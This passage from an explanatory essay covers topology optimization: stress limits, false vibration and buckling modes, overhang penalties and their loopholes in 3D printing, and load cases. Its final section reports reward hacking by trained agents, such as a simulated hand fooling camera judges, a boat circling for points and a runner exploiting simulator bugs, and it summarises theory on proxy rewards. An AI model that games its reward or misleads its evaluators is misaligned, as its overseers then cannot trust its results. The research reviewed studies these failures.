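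Raising $P$ narrows the gap but makes the search harder, because the merged function bends sharply wherever one element replaces another as the most stressed. Verbart and colleagues measured this on a cantilever, using a P-mean that needs no separate relaxation. The peak stress exceeded the limit by 69% at $P=4$, 31% at $P=12$ and 5.5% at $P=60$. The run at $P=60$ took 4,304 passes, compared with 627 at $P=4$. Above $P=60$, the search often failed to converge or left large grey areas.

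On the L-bracket, the design for $P=16$ still had a stress peak in the inner corner, 29% over the limit. At $P=24$ and above, the optimizer rounded the corner off. A finer mesh made the overshoot worse, because a P-mean averages a peak over more elements. At $P=32$, the overshoot grew from 12% to 26% as the number of elements increased 36-fold. The finer meshes also had faint ripples of density in the empty regions. Verbart and colleagues removed most of these ripples by leaving elements with a density below 0.04 out of the merged limit.

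Le and colleagues introduced a correction in 2010 that keeps the smooth formula but rescales it to match the true maximum. Pedrini and colleagues use it in this form:

$$c\,\sigma_{PN}\le 1,\qquad c_{\text{new}}=\frac12\left(c_{\text{old}}+\frac{\max_e\sigma_e}{\sigma_{PN}}\right),$$

with all stresses as fractions of the limit. If the 1,000 elements all have a stress of 1, the ratio on the right is 0.501. Starting from 1, the factor $c$ becomes 0.75, 0.63 and 0.56 on successive passes, and it approaches the value at which the corrected norm equals the true maximum. If a single element dominates, the ratio is almost 1 and $c$ stays near 1.

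The correction scales the current stress pattern using the pattern from earlier passes, so it works well once the design has nearly stopped changing. Until then, the optimizer is working towards a limit that keeps changing. Like Sigmund's gradient filter, the correction produces a practical result, but the optimizer is no longer solving a fixed mathematical problem.

### What the stress limit costs on the L-bracket

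Pedrini and colleagues first optimized a three-dimensional L-bracket for compliance alone, with material filling 30% of the space. They then repeated the optimization with stress limited to 70% of the first design's peak, using $P=10$, the square-root relaxation and the correction above. Before the runs, they predicted that peak stress would fall to at most 75% of its original value and that compliance would rise by at most 15%.

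The limited design rounded the inner corner and split the horizontal arm into more members. In every run, the peak relaxed stress fell to 0.700 of the original, exactly as required. The rise in compliance varied much more:

| Mesh and way of solving the equations | Rise in compliance |
|---|---|
| 256 × 256 × 80, standard | 3.6% |
| 96 × 96 × 32, standard | 12.0% |
| 96 × 96 × 32, a simpler iterative solver | 24.2% |
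| 96 × 96 × 32, double precision | 25.7% |
| 96 × 96 × 32, 10 times tighter tolerance | 26.3% |
| 96 × 96 × 32, 100 times tighter tolerance | 26.5% |

The five coarse runs solve the same problem, and without the stress limit their designs differed in compliance by less than 0.01%. With the limit, a change that should affect only the last digits of the calculation can more than double the compliance that the limit adds. The most likely explanation is that the stress-limited problem has several local minima, and tiny differences early in the search determine which one it reaches. The prediction held on the fine mesh but in only one of the five coarse runs, and the more accurate solutions gave the worse designs, so the 12.0% looks like a lucky result.

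The fine mesh's 3.6% also needs some caution. Pedrini and colleagues varied the solver only on the coarse mesh, so it is unclear how much luck contributed to the fine design. The two limits may also not be equally strict, because each is a fraction of a peak at a sharp corner, and that peak depends on the mesh. Under the corner formula, the computed peak for the same bracket and load would be up to 56% higher on a mesh 2.67 times finer. A limit set at 70% of a higher peak is looser, so the design loses less stiffness in meeting it.

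Pedrini and colleagues also exempted all elements within three element widths of a load or support from the stress limit. The exemption is reasonable because stress there depends heavily on how the program applies the forces, but someone still has to check those elements separately.

Peak stress is also harder to compute accurately than compliance. When Pedrini and colleagues reanalysed their coarse designs with another common element type, compliance changed by at most 1.0% and peak stress by up to 4.6%. Salazar de Troya and Tortorelli warn that designs based on inaccurate stresses don't perform in service as simulated. They attribute the inaccuracy to the fixed grid, where partly filled elements approximate the part's edge, and they refine the mesh during the optimization to compute stress more accurately.

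### False vibrations in empty space

A structure that vibrates at the same frequency as a nearby motor can shake itself apart, so engineers often want to raise its lowest natural frequency. A frequency grows with the square root of stiffness divided by mass. In the density method, stiffness is proportional to $\rho^p$ and mass to $\rho$, so the local frequency of a patch of material changes with its density as

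$$\frac{\omega(\rho)}{\omega(1)}=\sqrt{\frac{\rho^p}{\rho}}=\rho^{(p-1)/2}.$$

At a density of 0.1 and $p=3$, stiffness falls to 0.001 of the solid value but mass falls only to 0.1, so the frequency is a tenth of the solid's. At a density of 0.001, a typical stand-in for empty space, the frequency is a thousandth of the solid's. The lowest frequencies the program finds may then come from nearly empty regions vibrating while the structure stands still. *Investigation of localized modes in topology optimization of dynamic structures* traces these false modes to the penalty power in SIMP. The power that removes grey material in a stiffness problem thus causes a new evaluation error in a vibration problem.

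Unlike the checkerboard error, this one makes a design look worse than it is, so the optimizer is driven to remove false modes rather than produce them. It may add material to places that should stay empty, which raises the lowest computed frequency but leaves the frequency that matters in the real part unoptimized. The error is also easier to notice, since a plot of the false mode shows movement only where there is no structure.

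In *Maximization of eigenvalues using topology optimization*, Pedersen (2000) developed a method for removing these modes and used it to design a probe for an atomic force microscope. The usual corrections stop stiffness from falling so much faster than mass. For example, the program can keep the cube law above a density of 0.1 and set stiffness to $\rho/100$ below it. The two rules agree at 0.1. Below that, the ratio of stiffness to mass stays at 0.01, so no patch's frequency falls below a tenth of the solid value. Other programs reduce the mass of nearly empty elements instead.

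The method gives useful designs when applied with such care. In *On Design of a Backplate used in a Hearing Aid*, Pedersen optimized the supports of a perforated silicon plate in a tiny microphone. The optimized plate's computed lowest frequency was 23% higher than the conventional plate's.

### Buckling, false and real

Compliance omits buckling as well. Ferrari and Sigmund (2018), in *Revisiting topology optimization with buckling constraints*, began with a load held by two equal bars, the upper one in tension and the lower one in compression. This was the stiffest design, but the lower bar was slender and would bow sideways. As they raised the required buckling load, the optimizer thinned the upper bar and turned the lower one into a widening truss. Requiring a buckling load equal to the reference load raised compliance by 12%. Doubling the requirement raised it by 66% in the best of three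 runs that differed only in starting layout, and 75% in the worst.

Buckling calculations have false modes in empty regions too. The program compares an element's stiffness with the softening effect of the compression it carries. If both shrink together as density falls, a soft element that its neighbours squeeze hard can buckle long before the structure does. Ferrari and Sigmund use separate rules for the two quantities:

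$$\text{stiffness: } E_0+\rho^p(E_1-E_0),\qquad \text{softening: } \rho^pE_1,$$

where $E_1$ is the modulus of the solid and $E_0$, a millionth of that, is the modulus of empty space. At a density of 0.001 and $p=3$, stiffness keeps its floor of a millionth while the softening effect drops to a billionth, so the element no longer buckles early. The same idea appears in the short program that accompanies *Topology Optimization with linearized buckling criteria in 250 lines of Matlab* (2021).

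*Topology optimization under thermo-elastic buckling* (2022) lists other remedies. An early one ignores the softening effect in elements whose density and stress are both below chosen values, and a recent one identifies false modes and shifts them so that they don't interfere. *Finite Strain Topology Optimization with Nonlinear Stability Constraints* (2023) describes a direct test of another remedy, a fictitious mass term. The researchers analysed a compressed column on its own and then surrounded it with nearly empty elements, which produced false modes. Adding the mass term removed the false modes, and the results almost matched those for the column alone.

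Discarding modes is riskier than changing the formula because a program may discard a real failure. Ferrari and Sigmund check how much of each mode's energy lies in low-density regions, and in their tests the two separate rules had already prevented any false modes. *Towards solving large scale topology optimization problems with buckling constraints* (2019) deliberately ignores some local modes even in solid material. The justification is that the material there would fail from high stress before it buckled, which is sound reasoning only if someone also checks the stress.

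Coarse elements cause the opposite error, since they are too stiff in bending and make slender bars look safer than they are. Ferrari and Sigmund analysed a column whose exact buckling load is known. Ordinary four-node elements overestimated the load by 49% on a 10 × 4 mesh, 12% on a 20 × 4 mesh, and 0.5% on an 80 × 16 mesh. An improved four-node element was within 1% on every mesh, and its errors were safe underestimates.

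In the optimized trusses, many inner bars were only a few elements wide. Switching to the better element changed the total buckling load by less than 1%, so someone checking only that number would have found nothing wrong. But the structure buckled quite differently. In one design, analysis with the better element showed a single thin bar failing first, while analysis with the ordinary element showed hardly any strain in that bar. When Ferrari and Sigmund repeated the optimization with the better element, the inner bars were generally thicker and the weak bar was gone.

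Neither element addresses the sensitivity to small flaws that earlier designers had found in thin-walled struts. As Ferrari and Sigmund raised the required load, more buckling modes reached that load together, as two had in the clamped column. In a version with finer detail and less material, the buckling loads of the 24 lowest modes were within 30% of one another. Their calculation assumes a perfect structure, and in all but a few cases they recommend estimating the real buckling load with a nonlinear analysis, which takes more computation.

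## From 2004: loads left out and limits of the workshop

Guest, Prévost and Belytschko introduced a minimum bar width in 2004, partly because no tool can make arbitrarily thin bars. Engineers added other requirements after high-scoring designs proved impossible to make or failed under loads that nobody had listed. 3D printing removed some of the manufacturing limits, because a printer can build shapes that no mill or mould can, but it brought new ones.

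### Undersides that need support

A 3D printer builds a part in horizontal layers. If a layer reaches far beyond the one below it, the overhang has no support, and a printer that lays down molten plastic would be laying it on air. *Shape optimization and additive manufacturing* (Allaire, Dapogny and colleagues, 2021) describes a different problem with machines that melt metal powder. Rapid melting and solidifying leaves stresses in the metal, and a region without an anchor beneath it can warp as it cools.

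Workshops usually prop up overhangs with temporary supports. In metal printing these also conduct heat away, and van de Ven (2021) notes that making and removing them is costly and slow. Removal can also damage delicate features (Garcke, Lam and colleagues, 2021, *Overhang penalization in additive manufacturing via phase field structural topology optimization*). Designing a part that needs no supports is therefore better.

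The common rule is that an underside supports itself if it rises at least 45 degrees from the base plate. Garcke and colleagues give the usual reason, that about half of each layer's area then touches the layer below. Some researchers use 40 degrees, and the true limit depends on the printer and the material. Wits (2025) found laser settings that print unsupported overhangs in metal, using more energy per length of scan than normal. Nsiempba points out in a thesis that the overhang angle is only one of at least two interacting limits that strongly affect print quality. The angle is therefore a rough proxy for whether a particular machine can print a particular part.

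### Teeth that obey the rule

Allaire, Dapogny and colleagues tried turning the angle rule into a penalty on the part's surface:

$$P=\int_{\text{surface}}\big[\min(0,\;n_z+\cos\nu)\big]^2\,ds.$$

Here $n_z$ is the vertical component of a unit vector pointing straight out of the material, and $\nu$ is the limiting angle. On a flat underside the vector points down, so $n_z=-1$. With $\nu=45°$, the penalty there is $(1-0.707)^2 \approx 0.086$ per unit length. Vertical walls, upper surfaces and undersides at 45° or steeper incur no penalty.

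They tested the penalty on a beam in a space six times as long as it is high. Minimizing compliance alone gave long, nearly horizontal bars, which matter a great deal for stiffness. When they gave compliance and the penalty equal weight, the long bars stayed in place, but their edges broke up into small sloping teeth. The new design approximately met the angle requirement and lost little stiffness.

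Researchers call this the dripping effect. The teeth are useless because a printer builds upwards and would have to start each one at its tip, in mid-air. *On preventing the dripping effect of overhang constraints in topology optimization* (Garaigordobil, Ansola and Fernandez de Bustos, 2021) reports that such designs still cannot be printed without supports.

The loophole costs almost nothing. A tooth of width $w$ with sides at 45 degrees is $w/2$ high and has an area of $w^2/4$. Covering an underside of length $L$ takes $L/w$ teeth, with a total area of

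$$\frac{L}{w}\cdot\frac{w^2}{4}=\frac{Lw}{4}.$$

Narrower teeth therefore need less material, while the penalty stays at zero. For a flat bar 6 units long, teeth 0.05 wide use 0.075 units of area, and halving their width halves that area. The rule has made the problem ill-posed in the same way as the ribbed-plate problem, and only the mesh or the filter stops the teeth from shrinking further.

Garcke and colleagues trace the teeth to the penalty's lack of convexity. If the penalty is convex and proportional to edge length, replacing a straight edge with two sloping edges between the same endpoints can never reduce the total penalty. In their examples, the oscillating boundaries appeared with non-convex penalties.

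But no convex penalty can reproduce the 45-degree rule exactly. Two 45-degree edges, each 0.707 long, can replace a flat edge of length 1, and convexity means that the flat edge's penalty can't exceed their combined penalty. If the sloping edges have no penalty, the flat edge can't have one either. If their penalty is 1 per unit length, the flat edge's penalty is at most 1.41. A convex penalty can therefore penalize flat undersides up to 41% more than permitted slopes, but it can't forbid flat undersides while leaving those slopes unpenalized.

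Garaigordobil and colleagues attribute the teeth to the small neighbourhoods in which programs check the angle. Early in a search, when most of the layout is still grey, these checks encourage many thin props. Filtering and projection later break the props apart, leaving stumps that become teeth. The remedy is to check the angle in large windows at first and shrink them to 3 by 3 elements as the design sharpens. On a beam of 312 by 104 elements, starting windows up to 7 elements wide left many teeth, windows of 9 to 13 left fewer, and windows of 15 or more left none.

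The method also improved stiffness where material was scarce. On a cantilever filling 35% of its space, compliance was 12.8% lower than with an earlier method that used 3-by-3 windows throughout. With more material, the two methods gave similar compliance. But the final check is still the same local rule, so a toothed design could pass it, although the larger windows steer the search away from such designs.

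Commercial software has a related weakness. Ansys' manual page *AM Overhang Constraint* warns that one of its methods may still violate the angle limit along sharp lines. The surface has no well-defined direction there, so the program has no angle to measure.

### Scoring the part during its construction

Allaire, Bogosel and colleagues, in *Additive manufacturing & topology optimization*, conclude that geometric constraints on overhangs fail "most of the time". The alternative, which Allaire, Dapogny and colleagues introduced in the 2017 paper *Structural optimization under overhang constraints imposed by additive manufacturing technologies*, is to model the physical cause. For every height $h$, the program cuts away everything above $h$, fixes the rest to the base plate and lets gravity act on it. It then adds up the work that gravity does at all these stages:

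$$P_{\text{sw}}=\int_0^H c_h\,dh,\qquad c_h=\int_{\text{part below }h} g\cdot u_h\,dx,$$

where $g$ is the force of gravity per unit volume, $u_h$ is the resulting movement and $H$ is the height of the build chamber. Teeth now make the score worse. When the cut passes through them, their tips are loose pieces with nothing beneath, and gravity moves them a long way.

Allaire, Dapogny and colleagues required this total to fall to 50%, 30% or 10% of its value for the ordinary beam. The shapes improved, but the new measure favoured structures with a strong lower part and still allowed large, completely flat overhangs. They traced the overhangs to the assumption that each layer appears all at once. In the model, the first layer of a horizontal bar between two posts already spans the gap when gravity starts to act on it, whereas a real printer has to build that layer bit by bit over empty space.

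They then replaced gravity on the whole part with an artificial load on a thin slice at the top of each stage. This penalized flat overhangs better, but a three-dimensional bridge limited to 10% of the original value still had several small ones near its top.

These constraints need a structural analysis for each stage of construction, and Garcke and colleagues call them much more demanding to compute than an angle penalty. *Topology optimization including a model of the layer-by-layer additive manufacturing process* (2022) found in numerical tests that results can settle quickly as the modelled layers become thinner, so a fairly coarse division into layers may be enough. The paper's designs also avoided the teeth.

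In 2016 two groups proposed a cheaper approach that uses a filter to predict what the printer will produce. Matthijs Langelaar's version works upwards from the base plate. If $x_{i,j}$ is the density drawn in layer $i$ and column $j$, the printed density is

$$\xi_{i,j}=\min\Big(x_{i,j},\;\max\big(\xi_{i-1,j-1},\,\xi_{i-1,j},\,\xi_{i-1,j+1}\big)\Big).$$

An element therefore cannot be denser than the densest of the three elements beneath it. The program calculates compliance from the printed densities, so material that the printer could not build adds no stiffness.

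Suppose the optimizer produces a flat bar across a ten-element gap between two posts. The filter keeps one element beside each post in the bar's lowest row, two in the next, and so on until the gap closes in the fifth row. If the bar is at least five rows deep, it becomes an arch with 45-degree undersides. A bar three rows deep is cut in two and scores very poorly. A hanging tooth disappears row by row, starting at its tip.

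Gaynor and Guest (2016), in *Topology optimization considering overhang constraints*, allow material at a point only if a wedge-shaped region below it contains enough solid. The wedge can be made for different angles, whereas Langelaar's three-element rule gives 45 degrees on square elements, but the wedge needs a threshold for how much solid is enough. Neither filter accounts for weight or heat, so a long, thin prop can count as support even if it would bend during printing.

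Computing gradients also requires smooth approximations of the maximum and minimum in Langelaar's formula, which introduce a small error. For three equal densities, a P-norm with $P=40$ overstates the maximum by a factor of $3^{1/40}$, or 1.028. Over 50 layers this factor compounds to 3.9, enough to turn a support with density 0.25 into nearly solid material higher up. Langelaar adjusted the exponent so that the result is exact at a density of one half. At lower densities, the printed density then fades from layer to layer instead of growing.

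### Other rules that the optimizer satisfied badly

An optimizer can also use grey material to get around an overhang rule. In *Undercut and Overhang Angle Control in Topology Optimization*, Qian measured the horizontal length of all undersides by adding up how sharply the density increases in the upward direction. For an ordinary beam, this length was 6.48 and the compliance was 208.57. When Qian limited the length to 2.0, the optimizer filled much of the beam with nearly uniform grey, and compliance rose to 353.85. Density hardly changes within such a grey region, so the region adds almost nothing to the measured length.

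Adding a limit on greyness produced clear bars with a compliance of 299.71, still 44% above the ordinary beam's. This design also met the rule on undersides and was stiffer than the grey one, so the search that produced the grey design had stopped at a local minimum. Garaigordobil and colleagues found grey regions that acted as artificial supports under solid material. They discouraged these regions by starting the penalty power at 5 instead of 3 and raising it to as much as 11.

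One of Qian's designs contained a feature that had a permitted slope but could not support itself, because it sloped down to the side of the design space and ended there in mid-air. Qian added a separate constraint for narrow strips along the sides. Kumar and Fernández (2022), in *Topology optimization for additive manufacturing with length scale, overhang, and building orientation*, describe triangular pieces that also met the slope limit without supporting themselves and carried almost no load.

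The thickness limit had produced small round cavities. Fernández, Yang and colleagues enforced it by requiring a ring-shaped region around every point to be at least 5% empty. If the region were a full disc, one round hole with 22% of the disc's radius would meet this requirement. Earlier versions of the limit had also produced long, very thin cavities. Both kinds of cavity obstruct the removal of loose powder and the tools that cut away supports. A larger minimum cavity size would reduce the number of holes, but it would also give every inner corner a larger radius, which can reduce performance. Their limit on the gap between bars avoids this drawback.

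Powder can also remain trapped in a fully enclosed cavity. The program can detect such cavities by treating empty space as a heated conductor and solid material as an insulator. Sealed voids become hot, so the program can prevent them by limiting the highest temperature. However, a narrow tunnel to the outside lets the heat escape even if powder cannot pass through it, so the tunnel needs a separate minimum width.

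On a large printer, the width of the nozzle also limits the design. In *Topology Optimization for Large-Scale Additive Manufacturing* (2021), Fernández, Ayas and colleagues first required every bar to be exactly one nozzle wide. The designs suited the printer, but the restriction could reduce performance considerably. The second method loses less performance by optimizing a thin skeleton and then thickening it to the nozzle width. The skeleton also serves as a proposed path for the nozzle.

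### Loads that act separately

Manufacturing rules cover what the workshop can make, but a part also has to withstand everything that happens to it in use. The two-bar example failed because its only load case contained no sideways force. An engineer who lists every force can still make a similar mistake by putting them all into one load case.

Three bars, each of length 1, are joined end to end in a vertical line between a ceiling and a floor. A load of 1 pulls the upper joint up, and an equal load pulls the lower joint down. The bars' areas must add up to 1, and each bar's stiffness equals its area. If the two loads act together, they balance, so the optimizer puts all the material into the middle bar. This gives a compliance of 1 but leaves the bar attached to neither the ceiling nor the floor.

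If the loads can also act separately, each needs its own path to a support. Let the outer bars have area $a$ and the middle bar $b=1-2a$. The sum of the two separate compliances is

$$\frac{2(a+b)}{a(a+2b)}=\frac{2(1-a)}{a(2-3a)},$$

which is lowest at $a=0.42$ and $b=0.15$. Under both loads at once, this structure has a compliance of 2.73. The extra load cases have nearly tripled the nominal compliance, whereas correcting an unstable truss often cost about 1%. The price depends on how different the new load paths are from the old one.

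Uncertain loads often reduce to the same calculation. Suppose the load is $F_0+\sum_i z_i s_i d_i$, where $F_0$ is the expected load, each $d_i$ is a possible disturbance, $s_i$ is its typical size, and the $z_i$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging the compliance removes all the mixed terms and leaves

$$F_0^TK^{-1}F_0+\sum_i s_i^2\,d_i^TK^{-1}d_i.$$

The average compliance under random loads is the sum of the compliances for separate load cases. In the two-bar example, adding a sideways load case of size $e$ therefore gives the average compliance under a random sideways load with standard deviation $e$. Even with many possible random loads, the average requires only one extra analysis for each independent disturbance. A design with low average compliance can still break under a rare load, so an engineer may prefer to optimize for the worst case.

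### Designing for a missing piece

Aircraft engineers often require a structure to carry its loads after losing one member. In 2014 Miche Jansen and colleagues brought this fail-safe principle into topology optimization. Their program removes a fixed-size patch of material at each possible position in turn, calculates the compliance each time and minimizes the highest compliance. As in the robust formulation, a design that depends on a single bar scores very badly.

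In a small example of this trade-off, a load hangs from a joint one unit below a ceiling. The stiffest design is a single vertical bar, with a compliance of 1, but the load falls if that bar breaks. Adding a sloping bar on each side, attached to the ceiling a quarter of a unit from the vertical one, prevents this. A sloping bar provides only $\cos^4\theta=0.886$ times as much vertical stiffness as a vertical bar of the same volume, where $\theta$ is its angle from the vertical.

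Let the central bar have volume $v$ and the two side bars share $1-v$. If the central bar breaks, the compliance is $1/[0.886(1-v)]$. If a side bar breaks, the central one has to carry the whole load, because nothing would balance the sideways pull of the remaining side bar. The compliance is then $1/v$. The worst case is least bad when the two are equal:

| Design | Intact | After the worst break |
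|---|---|---|
| One vertical bar | 1.00 | load falls |
| 47% in the centre, 26.5% in each side bar | 1.06 | 2.13 |

The nominal penalty is 6%. It would be higher if the damage could cover a wider area, since the side bars would have to lean further out. The example also assumes that the joint survives.

The main practical difficulty is computing time. On Sigmund's half-beam of 60 by 20 elements, a patch of 5 by 5 elements has 896 possible positions, each needing its own analysis on every pass. In 2016 Ming Zhou and Raphael Fleury criticized this computing time and developed a version for industrial use, with a three-dimensional example of over 300,000 elements. Laying patches edge to edge would reduce the 896 analyses to 48, but it can open a new loophole, because the optimizer could run a bar along the line between two patches so that neither cuts right through it.

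### Bone-like infill

Jun Wu and colleagues took another approach in 2018, limiting the amount of material around every point so that the optimizer can't concentrate it in a few thick bars. The resulting structure resembles the porous inside of a bone. It has spare paths meant to handle other loads or breaks, which the engineer doesn't have to list.

Pedrini and colleagues measured the trade-off on a three-dimensional cantilever, comparing it with an ordinary design of the same volume:

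| Mesh | Sideways compliance relative to ordinary design | Nominal compliance relative to ordinary design |
|---|---|---|
| 221,000 elements | 0.957 | 1.163 |
| 4.2 million elements | 0.922 | 1.158 |

They correctly predicted that sideways compliance would fall and that nominal compliance would rise by at most 50%. But a 16% loss under the main load is a lot to accept for an 8% gain against a sideways one. An engineer who knows about the sideways load would do better to include it as a load case. Infill makes more sense for loads and damage that nobody can list in advance, though Pedrini and colleagues did not test damage.

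Their local limit was meant to keep every neighbourhood at most 60% solid, but the fullest one reached 87%. The program had merged the local limits with a P-mean, the same kind of average that let small stress peaks through.

Infill also helps against buckling. Consider a flat bar of solid material one unit wide. With the same amount of material, an engineer could make a bar 1.5 units wide, with a solid skin of 0.25 on each side and a half-dense core one unit wide. The best core that is equally stiff in all directions has a quarter of the solid stiffness. Along its length, the new bar has a stiffness of $0.5+0.25=0.75$. In bending, stiffness grows with the cube of the width, so relative to the solid bar it is

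$$(1.5^3-1^3)+0.25\cdot1^3=2.63.$$

The bar loses 25% of its stiffness under a direct pull or push, but its overall buckling load rises 2.6-fold. Compliance measures only stiffness, so minimizing it favors the thin solid bar. The calculation leaves out local buckling of the skin, which could occur at a lower load.

### Loading real parts

Anders Clausen, Niels Aage and Ole Sigmund tested this prediction in 2016 on printed beams. They compared optimized solid beams with beams that had a solid shell around porous infill. Depending on the infill, the beams with infill could have a buckling load more than four times that of a solid beam optimized under the same conditions. The experiments supported their numerical model, so the gain was not just an artifact of the calculation.

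A design can fail even under loads its designer knew about. In 2013 General Electric ran a public competition to redesign a jet engine bracket and specified the loads in advance. The company printed ten finalists in titanium and loaded them with 8,000 to 9,500 pounds, and one broke. The winning bracket weighed 327 grams, compared with 2,033 for the original. Entrants could use any design method, so the result doesn't measure how often topology-optimized designs fail.

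A physical test can expose errors that the optimizer and a later simulation share. Refining the mesh corrects the geometry but leaves the assumed material properties unchanged. Allaire, Dapogny and colleagues report that printed material often doesn't have the properties that theory predicts. Regions that melt and solidify together bond more strongly than regions that cool separately. Stiffness and strength therefore depend on direction and on the machine's path, which can depend on the part's shape.

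Optimization makes this kind of error more dangerous. Suppose a printed metal is only 60% as strong across its layers as along them, but the program uses the same strength for both directions. A stress-limited optimizer thins an upright bar until its stress reaches the supposed limit, so the bar breaks at 60% of the design load. A heavier, unoptimized part might have had enough spare material to carry the load despite the mistake.

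Tests can also reveal warping, rough undersides and internal defects, which a model of the finished shape does not include. But tests still depend on the choice of loads. General Electric applied the loads in its own rules, so its test could not have exposed a bracket's weakness under any other load.

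## 2016 to 2026: misspecified reward in trained AI systems

General Electric could test a printed bracket by loading it until it broke, but many AI agents only ever act inside a simulator. The simulator also computes their reward, so a mistake in its physics can earn them a higher score. Evolutionary methods, which improve programs by random variation and selection, have the same problem. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from that field, including cases where evolving programs exposed bugs that the researchers didn't know were in their code.

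The walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground resulted from an evaluation error of this kind. Another involved Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner that researchers often use to compare training methods. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 experiment in which the runner learned to turn cartwheels and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. A simulator, like the 1962 formula for the clamped column, can be accurate for ordinary behaviour and wrong for the extreme behaviour that optimization finds.

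Human judges make evaluation errors too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand trained to grasp a ball using feedback from people who watched it through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which made it look like it was grasping the ball.

In the racing game Coast Runners, the designers wanted a boat to finish the race quickly, and to help it learn they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. The reward didn't require the boat to finish, so it circled and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Collections of such examples show that these failures happen in many kinds of system, but not how often, because researchers mostly report the surprising runs.

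### When an incomplete objective does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a general rule in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, people value $L$ attributes of the world, but the designer can put only some of them into the proxy. More of any attribute is better, and each one uses up a shared resource. If the proxy contains the first $J$ attributes, the optimizer solves

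$$\max_s\;\hat U(s_1,\dots,s_J)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(s_1,\dots,s_L)\le 0,\quad s_k\ge b_k,$$

where $C$ measures how far the state exceeds the available resource and $b_k$ is the lowest possible value of attribute $k$.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. The true value is the sum of all four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a true value of 20. Maximizing the proxy instead gives 7.07 of each measured attribute and none of the other two, for a true value of 14.1.

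Their first theorem generalizes this result. If the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were higher, the optimizer could lower it, free some of the resource and use that to raise the proxy. The horizontal bar in the two-bar example shrank to nothing for the same reason.

Whether this does harm depends on what the omitted attributes are worth. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper by Neth, gives an example with two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. The true value is $x+y$, and the proxy is $x$ alone. Neither attribute can fall below zero, and the resource limit is $2^x+2^y\le 20$.

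Suppose the world starts at $x=y=3$, where the true value is 6. Some of the resource is still unused, so the optimizer can raise $x$ to 3.58 without changing $y$, which raises the true value to 6.58. After that, it can increase happiness ($x$) only by reducing beauty ($y$). It ends at $x=4.25$ and $y=0$, where the true value is 4.25. The proxy rises throughout, while the true value first rises and then falls below its starting point.

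If beauty could fall to −10, the optimizer would take it there, trading 10 of beauty for 0.07 of happiness and lowering the true value to −5.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large if some omitted attribute can fall far enough and a condition called compactness holds. Compactness means that for any level of true value, the states that reach this level within the resource limit form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, nobody can keep trading one attribute for another forever without the true value falling below that level.

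Compactness fails when the exchange rate between the attributes never gets worse. If the limit is $x+y\le5$, the true value is $x+2y$, and the proxy is $y$, then every unit moved from $x$ to $y$ raises the true value, so optimizing the proxy is harmless however far it goes.

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons. First, it can hold when the proxy does no harm. If the happiness-and-beauty world starts at $x=y=2$, the same optimization raises its value from 4 to 4.25. The lower limit on beauty prevents a loss. Second, compactness rules out any true value with a lower limit. If an S-shaped curve maps $x+y$ into the range from 0 to 1, every state keeps its rank and the optimizer does the same damage, but the condition no longer holds.

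Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, compares the end with the beginning. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and that every possible state with this attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. It holds for the start at 3 and 3 but not for the start at 2 and 2. The two-bar structure also satisfies it if the search begins with some material in the horizontal bar, because every design without that bar is unstable. (A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, guarantees only that the proxy's optimum falls short of the best possible state.)

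Both papers describe the result of a complete optimization but not how quickly harm arises along the way, so an optimizer that stops early may do good. They also assume that the program correctly measures the attributes in the proxy, so their models don't cover checkerboards or sliding walkers.

### Rewards that never disagree

Skalse and colleagues asked for a stronger guarantee, that no improvement in the proxy can ever make the true result worse. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total of the true reward under a policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ the expected total of the proxy. They call the two rewards hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

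$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

In one example, a cleaning robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot can't partly clean a room, because no choice of rooms then scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner.

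The second proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else. It scores 0.6 on both rewards. Another policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5, so it scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, even though the owner would prefer the second.

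Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards values every policy equally.

The proof is short if a policy may toss a coin at the start and stick to the result. Suppose two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, so that they share a best policy and a worst one. Choosing between these two with a weighted coin can produce any value in between. Every other policy therefore has the same value as some weighting under the first reward and some weighting under the second. If these weightings differed, one halfway between them would score higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, which contradicts the assumption. The weightings must therefore be equal, so the two rewards rank all policies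 alike. Skalse and colleagues needed a longer argument for policies that make a new choice at each step.

Useful unhackable proxies always exist when the set of policies is finite, but this guarantee does not apply to a neural network that assigns probabilities to its actions, because it can represent infinitely many policies.

Hackability is a yes-or-no property that doesn't measure how much the proxy and true reward disagree, so the theorem is less alarming than it sounds. The score that assumed too small a sideways load also ranked some designs wrongly, but the two-bar design it produced stood up and was only moderately worse than the best one. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts cases in which an excellent policy has a low proxy reward, even though training is unlikely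 to find such a policy.

### Why more optimization can make things worse

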